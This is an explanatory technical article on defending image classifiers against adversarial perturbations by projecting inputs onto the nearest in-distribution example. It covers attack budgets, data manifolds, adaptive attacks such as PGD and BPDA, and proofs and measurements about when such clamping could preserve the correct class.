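# Clamping Inputs to the Nearest In-Distribution Example as a Defence against Adversarial Attacks

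## What is an adversarial input, and what counts as in-distribution?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard example is a photograph with a change too faint for a person to notice, which makes an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a list of classes) choose the wrong class. Researchers have known about this weakness in neural networks for more than a decade and have proposed many defences. Some leave the model unchanged and add a preprocessor, a program that cleans each input before the model receives it. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) describes the ideal preprocessor as one that replaces any input with the nearest one that the model's ordinary data could have contained. The paper treats adversarial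 inputs as ones the ordinary data would never contain, so this replacement should give the model something it can classify correctly. Whether that works depends on what the attacker may change and on what counts as an input the data could contain.

### The attacker's budget

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research relies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. If x is the original picture and δ is the attacker's change, a list of the same length, then the altered picture is x+δ. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual two conditions for a successful attack. The model's top class for x+δ must differ from the correct class of x, and the size of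 δ must not exceed a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct answer.

Two measures of size are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. Each value can therefore move up or down by at most eight of those steps, about 3% of the range, so 0.500 could become anything from 0.469 to 0.531.

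The choice of distance affects which changes an attacker can make. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of about 1.73, so an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 allows it, but it is about 32 times too large for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 attacks in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) could therefore concentrate on the salient parts of an image, which is harder under an ℓ∞ limit on every pixel.

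Both budgets describe an attacker who can edit the image file, not someone standing in front of a camera. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi et al., 2026) points out that a faint change to the whole image would require altering everything in the camera's field of view, so in practice the attacker would have to break into the system itself. Putting a sticker in the scene is much easier. In a patch attack, the attacker changes one region of the image and leaves the rest alone. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) defines the attack as having no limit on the pixel values inside that region.

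Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*. The image classifier VGG16 classified their photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker's pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker could print it and use it in a scene nobody had seen in advance. People can see the sticker, but that does not prevent the attack where no person checks the images.

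### The data distribution and its support

The data distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's ordinary inputs come. Its support is, roughly, the smallest set of inputs that holds all the probability.

Suppose that every input is a pair of numbers, a point in a plane, and that the ordinary data always fall on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. That circle is the support. The point (1, 0) is on it, but the point (1.1, 0), only 0.1 away, is not. The support is one-dimensional, although the plane is two-dimensional, because one number, the angle, is enough to specify a point on the circle. Researchers who assume that real data lie on a thin, smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it call that surface the data manifold.

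Density is a different notion, and it fits the circle badly because it measures probability per unit of area (or of volume, in more dimensions), and a curve has no area. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) uses a curve in a plane to show that any ordinary density that is nonzero only on the curve adds up to zero probability, so such data have no density in the usual sense. Adding a small random nudge to every data point fixes this by turning the circle into a fuzzy ring, with a density that is high along the original circle and falls off quickly on both sides.

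The blurred ring has no sharp edge, however, so someone has to choose where in-distribution stops. One criterion accepts every point within a chosen distance of the circle. Another accepts every point whose density exceeds a chosen threshold. If the data rarely fall on one stretch of the circle, a point there is on the support but has a low density, so the first criterion accepts it and the second may reject it. "In-distribution" therefore means little without a stated criterion. It also depends on the dataset. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, note that a natural photograph from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, counts as out-of-distribution for a model whose ordinary inputs come from CIFAR-10.

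Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that real images lie on something like a thin surface. Filling in pixels at random will practically never produce a natural image, so natural images take up almost none of the space of possible images. A natural image also stays natural when slightly deformed, which suggests that natural images form a connected surface instead of scattered dots. Measurements support this. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimation methods on 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels. Seven methods gave between 8 and 15 dimensions, and the eighth gave 85. For the classes of CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues obtained about 10 or about 20 dimensions out of 3,072, depending on the method, though they warn that the method behind the larger figure tends to underestimate.

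The exact number is therefore uncertain. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) argues in favour of the idea itself but describes it as controversial. Real data may cluster near a surface without lying exactly on it, or the surface may have more dimensions in some places than in others. But all of the estimates are far below the number of pixels.

### Do adversarial inputs leave the manifold?

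Adversarial perturbations usually move an input off the data manifold. A point on a circle in the plane has one direction along the curve and one away from it. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 independent directions, of which perhaps a few dozen run along the manifold, so an attacker who ignores the manifold will almost certainly step off it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on images they had generated themselves, so they knew the manifold. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape and size, then attacked a classifier of these images. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that their rendering process could have produced with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original, so the distance back to the manifold was about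 equal to the size of the attacker's change, as happens when a change points straight out from the surface. *GeoDetect* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that attacks pushed its internal representations of images into directions that clean images rarely use, although this concerns the representations and not the pixels.

There are exceptions, and attackers can look for them. Stutz and colleagues also ran a search limited to images that a generative model fitted to the data could produce. They still found errors, for instance after the search had removed the tail of a handwritten 8, but these were much harder to find.

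*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives a cleaner case, in effect the circle example in 500 dimensions. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point came from. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But a search that stayed on the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial inputs were in-distribution by the strictest criterion available.

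Attackers may even have their own reason to stay close to the data. The method in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls an attack back toward the manifold as the attacker builds it, within the same budget, because changes that stray far from the data tend to fool only the model the attacker developed them on.

### A preprocessor in front of a classifier

The preprocessor f cleans the input before the base classifier g classifies it, so the output for an attacked input x+δ is g(f(x+δ)). Early preprocessors were simple image operations such as JPEG compression, blurring or reducing the number of colours. Their designers hoped these would remove the attacker's faint pattern and leave the subject of the picture intact.

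Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that such a system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change δ within the budget, so an input counts as a failure if even one δ succeeds. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at the 8/255 budget. A preprocessor can lower clean accuracy by damaging inputs that nobody has attacked.

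Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. The robust accuracy they report is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these did not. How close it is to the true value depends on the attacks used.

### Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's design and weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes the attacker also knows the defence, except that if the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. An adaptive attack is designed with this knowledge against the particular defence under test. Three techniques recur in such attacks.

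**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is the standard attack. It starts at or near x and computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD moves every value a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one ℓ∞ step is

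xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where y is the correct class, α the step size and Π the projection. Projection means moving a point to the closest point of a given set; here the set is the budget around x, whereas a clamping defence projects onto the in-distribution inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all much alike. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

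**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** deals with preprocessors that have no usable gradient. Suppose that f rounds every colour value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues observed that a preprocessor of this kind returns something close to its input, f(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, when computing a gradient. The attacker runs the real f, computes the gradient of g at f(x), and applies the resulting step to x. The directions are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still succeeds. The forward pass must use the real preprocessor. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and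 useless against another.

**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. If f adds random noise or crops the picture at random, the gradient from one run depends on that run's random choices, so a step that helps on one run may hurt on the next. The attacker runs the defence n times on the same input, averages the n gradients and follows the average. Each step therefore takes n times as much computation.

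An attack that ignores the preprocessor is a poor test of it. Such an attack finds a δ that fools g alone, which is the pattern f was designed to remove. A good result shows only that f disrupts this pattern, and some other δ within the same budget might still pass through f and fool g. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all from a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong because attacks could not use their gradients. Using BPDA, EOT and a related technique, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

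Testing improved after that, but not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen later defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although the designers of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive tests. Most of the defences added no robustness. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this work can't be automated and that each defence needs an attack designed for it.

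The main alternative to a preprocessor is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Developers run an attack such as PGD against the network throughout training and train it to classify the attacked inputs correctly, so that it learns to keep its loss low even at the worst δ within the budget. This takes far more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. It also requires retraining the classifier, whereas a preprocessor can be placed in front of an existing one.

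## What would the ideal preprocessor do?

Feng and colleagues define the ideal preprocessor as the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all functions f that turn one input into another, it is the one that changes its inputs least while returning only in-distribution ones:

minimise over f:  E[ v( f(x+δ) − (x+δ) ) ],  subject to c(f(x)) = 0.

The symbols have these meanings:

- x and δ are again the original input and the attacker's change. x comes from the data distribution D, and δ from S, the set of changes within the budget.
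- v measures the size of a difference, for instance as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Here it measures how far f moves the input it receives.
- c is the constraint function, which equals 0 exactly when an input is in-distribution.
- E is the average over random choices of x and δ.

The published constraint covers only f(x), the output for an unaltered input. A function that returns every input unchanged therefore trivially solves the problem as written, because x is already in-distribution and the average distance is zero, but it is useless as a defence. According to the text around the formula, f is applied to "all natural and adversarial inputs" and every output is meant to be in-distribution. The constraint should therefore be c(f(x+δ)) = 0 for every x and every δ in S.

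### One problem for each input

With that correction, the problem splits into many small ones. Write z for the input that arrives, x+δ. The output that f gives for one z places no limit on its output for another, so the best f simply does the best it can for each z:

f(z) = the point u with c(u) = 0 that makes v(u − z) smallest.

No function that meets the constraint can move any z by less than its distance to the nearest in-distribution input, so none can have a lower average. The ideal preprocessor is thus a projection onto the set of in-distribution inputs. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) gives general conditions under which an average can be minimised by treating each input separately. Roughly, the set of allowed functions has to be wide enough that the output for one input can be changed without affecting the others. A neural network of fixed size does not meet this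 condition, because adjusting its weights to improve the output for one photograph also changes the outputs for others.

Averaging over δ is an odd choice for a security problem, since attackers do not pick their changes at random. Robust accuracy depends on the worst δ for each x, as does the measure of error in Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Using the average instead of the worst case hardly matters for the exact solution, because the formula above gives the closest in-distribution point for every z, including the one the attacker chooses. It matters a great deal for an approximation, because if a trained preprocessor fails on one in a million of the changes in S, those failures barely affect the average, but an attack such as PGD searches for them. The problem also does not include the correct class of x, so the ideal preprocessor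 minimises a distance without guaranteeing that the base classifier gets the answer right.

### An example on the circle

Suppose again that the support of the data is the circle of radius 1, and let c(u) be the difference between 1 and the distance of u from the origin. The input z = (1.2, 0.5) is √(1.44 + 0.25) = 1.3 from the origin, so c(z) = 0.3 and z is out-of-distribution. With the ℓ2 distance, the closest point on the circle lies on the straight line from z to the origin. Dividing both coordinates of z by 1.3 gives this point, f(z) = (0.923, 0.385), which is 0.3 from z. No point on the circle is closer, because z is 1.3 from the origin and every point on the circle is 1 from it.

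The answer depends on v:

| How v measures a change | Where (1.2, 0.5) goes |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | (0.923, 0.385) |
| Largest change to one coordinate (ℓ∞) | (0.964, 0.264) |
| Number of coordinates changed | (0.866, 0.5) |

The last row has a tie, because (−0.866, 0.5) also differs from z in one coordinate. The table shows the point that is nearer in ordinary distance. Ties can occur with ordinary distance too, since the origin is equally far from every point on the circle. A complete definition of f therefore needs a rule for choosing among equally close points.

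### Properties of the ideal preprocessor

An in-distribution input stays unchanged, because the closest in-distribution point to it is itself. Feng and colleagues therefore expect no loss of clean accuracy. This requires c to accept all natural inputs. If c wrongly rejects 2% of ordinary photographs, f will alter those photographs, and the classifier may get some of them wrong.

Applying an ideal preprocessor f repeatedly has the same effect as applying it once, since the first pass already returns an in-distribution input, so the extra passes would add no protection. Blurring a picture a second time, by contrast, blurs it further.

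The preprocessor also receives only the sum x+δ and cannot separate the two parts, as Feng and colleagues point out. Clamping therefore returns a plausible input, but not necessarily the one the attacker started with. In the circle example, the attacker might have started from (1, 0) and added (0.2, 0.5), or started from (0.8, 0.6) and added (0.4, −0.1). Both give (1.2, 0.5), so f must return the same point for both. With the ℓ2 distance, that point is 0.39 from the first original and 0.25 from the second.

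Feng and colleagues also hope that f will leave alone any features the attacker did not change, but the definition does not guarantee this. Suppose the original was (0.866, 0.5) and the attacker changed only the first coordinate, to 1.2. The ℓ2 version of f also moves the second coordinate, from 0.5 to 0.385. Counting changed coordinates instead restores the original exactly, which makes that measure attractive against patch attacks. But if the same attacked input came from (1, 0), counting gives a point 0.52 away from the original, further than the ℓ2 answer, so no single v is best against every attack.

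### What can serve as the test

Feng and colleagues want the preprocessor to find the nearest point that satisfies some specification of the data distribution, whether or not anyone has collected that point. They explicitly rule out using the nearest training example instead. Suppose the training set on the circle consists of (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The nearest training example to (1.2, 0.5) is (1, 0), although the circle has closer points. A nearest-example rule would also move (0.8, 0.6), which is already on the circle, a distance of 0.63 to (1, 0), whereas the ideal preprocessor would leave it unchanged.

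Feng and colleagues note that the specification c could be any reliable out-of-distribution detector, a program that distinguishes natural inputs from unnatural ones. Such detectors usually produce a score, so c can be 0 when the score is on the acceptable side of a threshold and 1 otherwise.

When c uses a threshold, clamping tends to produce outputs that are among the least typical inputs c accepts, because it moves an input only until it barely passes the test. For example, if c accepts everything within 0.05 of the circle, the closest acceptable point to (1.2, 0.5) is (0.969, 0.404), which is on the outer edge of the accepted ring.

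Clamping also requires a more reliable detector than ordinary use does. Normally a detector classifies only the inputs that people send it. Clamping in effect searches all the inputs around z for the closest one that c accepts, so if c accepts an unrealistic input by mistake, f will return it whenever it is the closest.

### Earlier defences that moved inputs toward the data

Researchers were moving inputs back toward the data before 2022. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) tested a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn corrupted inputs into clean ones, and found that it removed a significant part of the adversarial noise. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined detectors, which reject inputs far from the data manifold, with a "reformer", which moves the remaining inputs toward it. They wrote that an ideal reformer would not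 change how the classifier labels normal inputs and would bring adversarial inputs close to normal ones. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, defined projection as finding the closest image that a generative model can produce. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, treated such projections as a class of defences; Somesh Jha also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Feng and colleagues (2022) present the link between preprocessing and out-of-distribution detection as their contribution, though MagNet already used both as separate steps. In the 2022 formulation, a single function, c, determines both whether an input needs changing and what it may become. c need not come from a generative model, and the paper's experiments used three hand-written tests for patches.

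### Clamping or rejecting

A system could use the same c to block suspicious inputs instead of repairing them. It would return the base classifier's answer g(z) when c(z) = 0 and no answer otherwise. A clamping system always returns an answer, g(f(z)).

Rejection works well when a person can review the blocked inputs. It is harder to use in a self-driving car, which still needs to process its camera input when a strange sticker is in view. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a system may also be satisfied if the system rejects its inputs.

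Clamping has trouble with inputs that have no right answer. Meng and Chen give the example of giving a handwritten-digit classifier a picture with no digit in it. Clamping would turn the picture into the nearest digit, and the classifier would label it as usual. The distance that f moves an input can help detect such cases. Jalal and colleagues describe, as a target for their own attack, a procedure that rejects an input if it is at least η from its projection and otherwise classifies the projection. With η = 0.5 on the circle, the procedure would classify the projection of (1.2, 0.5), which is 0.3 away, and reject (3, 4), which is 4 from its projection.

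Rejecting seems easier, since the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr proved that the two tasks are closer than they look. Suppose that a rejecting system is robust up to distance ε. It classifies x correctly, and for every input within ε of x it either gives the correct class or rejects. Now the attacker produces some z within ε/2 of x:

1. If the system accepts z, its answer is correct, because z is within ε of x.
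2. If it rejects z, search for the closest input u that it accepts. This u is at most ε/2 from z, because x itself is an accepted input that close.
3. The distance from x to u is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the system's answer for u is correct.

Step 2 is clamping, so a clamping system with the same c and classifier is robust up to at least ε/2, provided that v is the distance that defines the budget. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a rejecting system robust up to ε. Both constructions may need an impractically long search for neural networks, so they are little help in building a fast defence.

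They do provide a check on claims about detectors. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detection defences and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Tramèr thought it more likely that the claims were mistaken than that a dozen breakthroughs had gone unnoticed, since most of these defences had not been tested against adaptive attacks. The "reliable" detector that Feng and colleagues mention is therefore a very demanding requirement, because anyone who had one that worked against small perturbations would already have a robust classifier, though a slow one.

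Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, likewise proved that detection and repair are equivalent for classification when attacker and defender both have limited resources. They also constructed, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a generative task (one with many correct outputs for each input) where repair is possible but detection is not.

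Tramèr's proof does not cover patch attacks, which Feng and colleagues used to test their method. Step 3 adds two distances, but patch sizes do not add in this way. Changing one corner of a picture and then the opposite corner is not the same as applying one patch of twice the size. The proof therefore does not show that a reliable patch detector guarantees that clamping will restore the correct answer.

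## Would an ideal preprocessor stop adversarial attacks?

An ideal preprocessor would defeat every attack within the budget if inputs of different classes were far enough apart and the base classifier were right about every in-distribution input near the original. Standard image datasets seem to meet the first condition, although nobody can check this completely. The second condition is harder to meet.

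### Why the clamped input keeps its class

Take an in-distribution input x and an attacked version z = x+δ, where the size of δ is at most ε. Suppose f measures closeness with the same distance used to measure the size of δ.

1. The original x is an in-distribution input, and it is at most ε from z.
2. f(z) is the closest in-distribution input to z, so it can't be further from z than x is. It is therefore also at most ε from z.
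3. Going from x to z and then to f(z) covers at most ε + ε, so f(z) is at most 2ε from x.

If every in-distribution input of another class is more than 2ε from x, then f(z) must have the same class as x. The preprocessor doesn't have to recover x to preserve its class.

The distance that f minimises has to match the one that limits the attacker. If the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but f minimises ℓ2 distance, the attack and the clamping can each move the picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, so classes would have to be more than 3.48 apart in ℓ2 distance. For patch attacks, the argument works if f minimises the number of changed pixels. A 5-by-5 patch changes at most 25 pixels, so the clamped picture differs from the original in at most 50.

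An example with two points on a line shows that the 2ε condition cannot be relaxed. Suppose the only in-distribution inputs are 0, a cat, and 1, a dog. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can move the cat to 0.4 at most, and f maps it back to 0. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move it to 0.6, and f maps it to 1. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move it to 0.5, which is equally close to both inputs. No other defence could do better at that point, because 0.5 might be an altered cat or an altered dog, and any single answer is wrong for one of them.

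*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) uses the same reasoning to prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the support of each class and picks the nearest class. This gives the same answers as clamping the input and then labelling the result correctly.

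The guarantee also depends on which inputs count as in-distribution. If the criterion excludes a natural input x, the guarantee does not cover x, because x is no longer a candidate for f(z). A looser criterion keeps x as a candidate but brings the classes closer together. If two classes are 0.3 apart and the criterion includes everything within 0.05 of either, the included regions are 0.2 apart.

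### How far apart are real classes?

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. They used four collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes).

| Collection | Usual budget ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap from a test image to a training image |
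|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets exceed the required gap, SVHN by the least. Many researchers use a larger budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and its classes are far enough apart for that too. A few images were exceptions. To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three duplicated pairs and two very noisy images.

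Other collections look similar. *OCCAM* (2024) found that images from different classes of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are typically well separated under several measures of distance between the features that neural networks extract from them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. This is a problem for a defence that looks up the nearest stored example, but not for the ideal preprocessor, because x itself is always a candidate.

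These measurements compare finite samples, though, and the guarantee concerns the whole support, where the classes can be much closer together. In the two-sphere dataset of Gilmer and colleagues, the classes are only 0.3 apart, but random points in 500 dimensions are rarely near each other. In a sample of 10,000 points from each sphere, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 1.4 apart, almost five times the true gap.

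Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the supports of real classes may be closer together than the sampled images are. They argue that such close images must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets, so they still expect high robust accuracy on those sets. This argument is less reassuring for clamping, because the preprocessor can return any in-distribution input, even one so unusual that nobody has ever photographed it, and the attacker chooses where the search starts.

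### The base classifier still has to be right

The 2ε argument shows that f(z) has the right class, but the base classifier g must still classify it correctly. If g mislabels a short stretch of the circle of radius 1 around (0.980, 0.199), an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move (1, 0) there, since the distance is about 0.2. The preprocessor returns the moved point unchanged because it is already in-distribution, so g mislabels it.

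The robustness of the whole system therefore depends on how close x is to an in-distribution input that g misclassifies. If there is one within ε of x, the attack succeeds. If there is none within 2ε, and no other class is that close, the attack fails. Otherwise, the result depends on the shape of the support. On the circle with ε = 0.2, the attacker can move the clamped point by at most about 0.201. The clamped point can move by close to 2ε only if the support has gaps it can jump across, as in the example with two points.

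*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved a version of this result for data from a generative model. For each image, the paper compared the smallest change of any kind that alters the classifier's answer with the smallest change that does so while keeping the image within what the model can generate. With clamping, the first change is at least half as large as the second.

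Their measurements indicate how much this could help. They attacked several classifiers on images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and expressed the size of each change as a percentage of the average ℓ2 distance between an image and an all-zero image. For a Wide ResNet, an accurate standard network, an unrestricted change of 0.02% was enough to alter the answer on a quarter of the images, compared with 0.59% when the altered images had to stay in-distribution. Ideal clamping would therefore raise the change needed from 0.02% to at least 0.295%, almost fifteen times as much. For a network with adversarial training, it would raise it from 0.20% to at least 0.415%, only about twice as much. These figures rely on attacks that may have missed smaller changes, especially in-distribution ones, which are harder to find.

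Attackers have exploited in-distribution mistakes in practice. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network. Jalal and colleagues searched for images that the network could itself produce, that were within the allowed distance of a real handwritten digit, and that the classifier got wrong. Defense-GAN should change such images little, because its network can already produce them. The attack reduced accuracy to 3%, whereas the earlier attack by Athalye and colleagues had left it at 55% with the same distance limit. The network only approximates the data distribution, so some of the successful images may be ones that no real person would write.

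Jalal and colleagues also showed that the distance bound weakens when the approximation is imperfect. If the closest image that the network can generate is within η of the original, the clamped versions of the original and the attacked image can be up to 2ε + 2η apart, instead of 2ε.

### Mistakes on the two spheres

The two-sphere dataset allows a cleaner test because its support is known exactly. An ideal preprocessor would rescale every input to length 1 or 1.3, whichever is closer. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the clamped point keeps its class as long as ε is below 0.15.

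Gilmer and colleagues trained their network, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 50 million points. To look for errors on the spheres, they modified PGD to rescale the point to its original length after every step. This kept the point on its sphere, so its true class could not change. Clamping would therefore not change the errors this search found, which were at an average distance of 0.18.

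With a budget just under 0.15, however, the attacker could move a clamped point only about 0.15 along the sphere, which is short of that average. Ideal clamping might therefore protect this network at most points. It would do less for an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest mistake on the inner sphere is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of the sphere that the network gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. An attacker with a budget of 0.14 could reach a mistake from most points, even though the preprocessor is perfect and the classes are far enough apart.

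This is because almost all of the area of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator. Mistakes are furthest from a typical point when they are gathered in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. Three networks of very different sizes all came close to this maximum distance.

More accurate training does help. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, with a design suited to spheres, on an unlimited supply of data. It learned an exactly correct boundary and had no adversarial inputs. When they trained it on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial inputs.

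### Does the same limit apply to real images?

Mistakes probably don't have to be as close to real images as they do to points on the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images, yet the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to a mistake was 1.3. So the geometry of handwritten digits doesn't force mistakes to be nearly as close as they are in practice.

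Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, examined this using images from generative models with a separate generator for each class. They derived a limit on robust accuracy from the classifier's ordinary error rate and from L, which measures how quickly the generated image changes with the generator's input. If ε/L were 1, no classifier with an error rate of at least 5% could exceed about 75% robust accuracy. In their experiments the ratio was well below 1, so the limit was much looser.

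On generated photographs of ten ImageNet classes, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the limit on robust accuracy was 81.8% for classifiers with an error rate of 15% or more. Two networks trained with forms of adversarial training reached only 47.1% and 49.1% under PGD. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the attack to images that the generator could produce, robust accuracy was much higher and closer to the limit. They concluded that earlier proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. The result also suggests that most of the nearby mistakes were out-of-distribution, so ideal clamping would remove them. But the restricted search is difficult and can miss mistakes if it starts from a bad point, so the true in-distribution figure may be lower.

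Stutz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about where ordinary attacks end up. For the rendered letters, they searched over position, shear, size and rotation for the image closest to the attacked one, and almost always found the original. The manifold of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is unknown, so they approximated it crudely with the flat surface through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours, and projected the attacked image onto that surface. Here too, the attacks had moved almost straight away from the surface.

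An ideal preprocessor should therefore undo most attacks of this kind, but there are two reasons for caution. Stutz and colleagues fixed the letter and font at their true values during the search, whereas a real preprocessor would not know them and might find a closer image of a different letter. The attacks also targeted a classifier with no preprocessor. An attacker who knew about the clamping would have no reason to leave the manifold, and would instead look for images on it that the classifier gets wrong.

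### Is the classifier as vulnerable as before?

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, object to the whole approach on the grounds that the classifier behind the projection is "as vulnerable to adversarial examples as before". They argue that in any dataset with a natural amount of variation, some in-distribution change will almost always fool this classifier, and an attacker can find an input that produces that change after projection. They also note that many adversarial images still look like normal data to people. Their own model therefore has no separate classifier behind a projection.

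An ideal preprocessor would remove every mistake outside the support of the data distribution, so "as vulnerable as before" is too strong, although the objection is correct that clamping leaves the classifier unchanged. When Fawzi and colleagues measured distances on the Wide ResNet, the remaining mistakes were about thirty times further away than the closest mistakes overall. An image can also look normal to a person and still be out of distribution. Stutz and colleagues point out that some background pixels in EMNIST always have the same value, so if an attacker changes them, the resulting image has zero probability, even if nobody can see the difference.

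Jang and colleagues describe the favourable case, in which the classifier separates the manifolds of the different classes perfectly. Every mistake must then lie off the manifolds, and projection can be expected to correct it. They illustrated this with three datasets of points in a plane, projecting onto the true manifolds and using classifiers deliberately trained badly. They plotted the decision boundaries but did not report robust accuracy. Two dimensions are also an easy setting. Gilmer and colleagues found no mistakes on their spheres in two dimensions, even after training on only 100 points.

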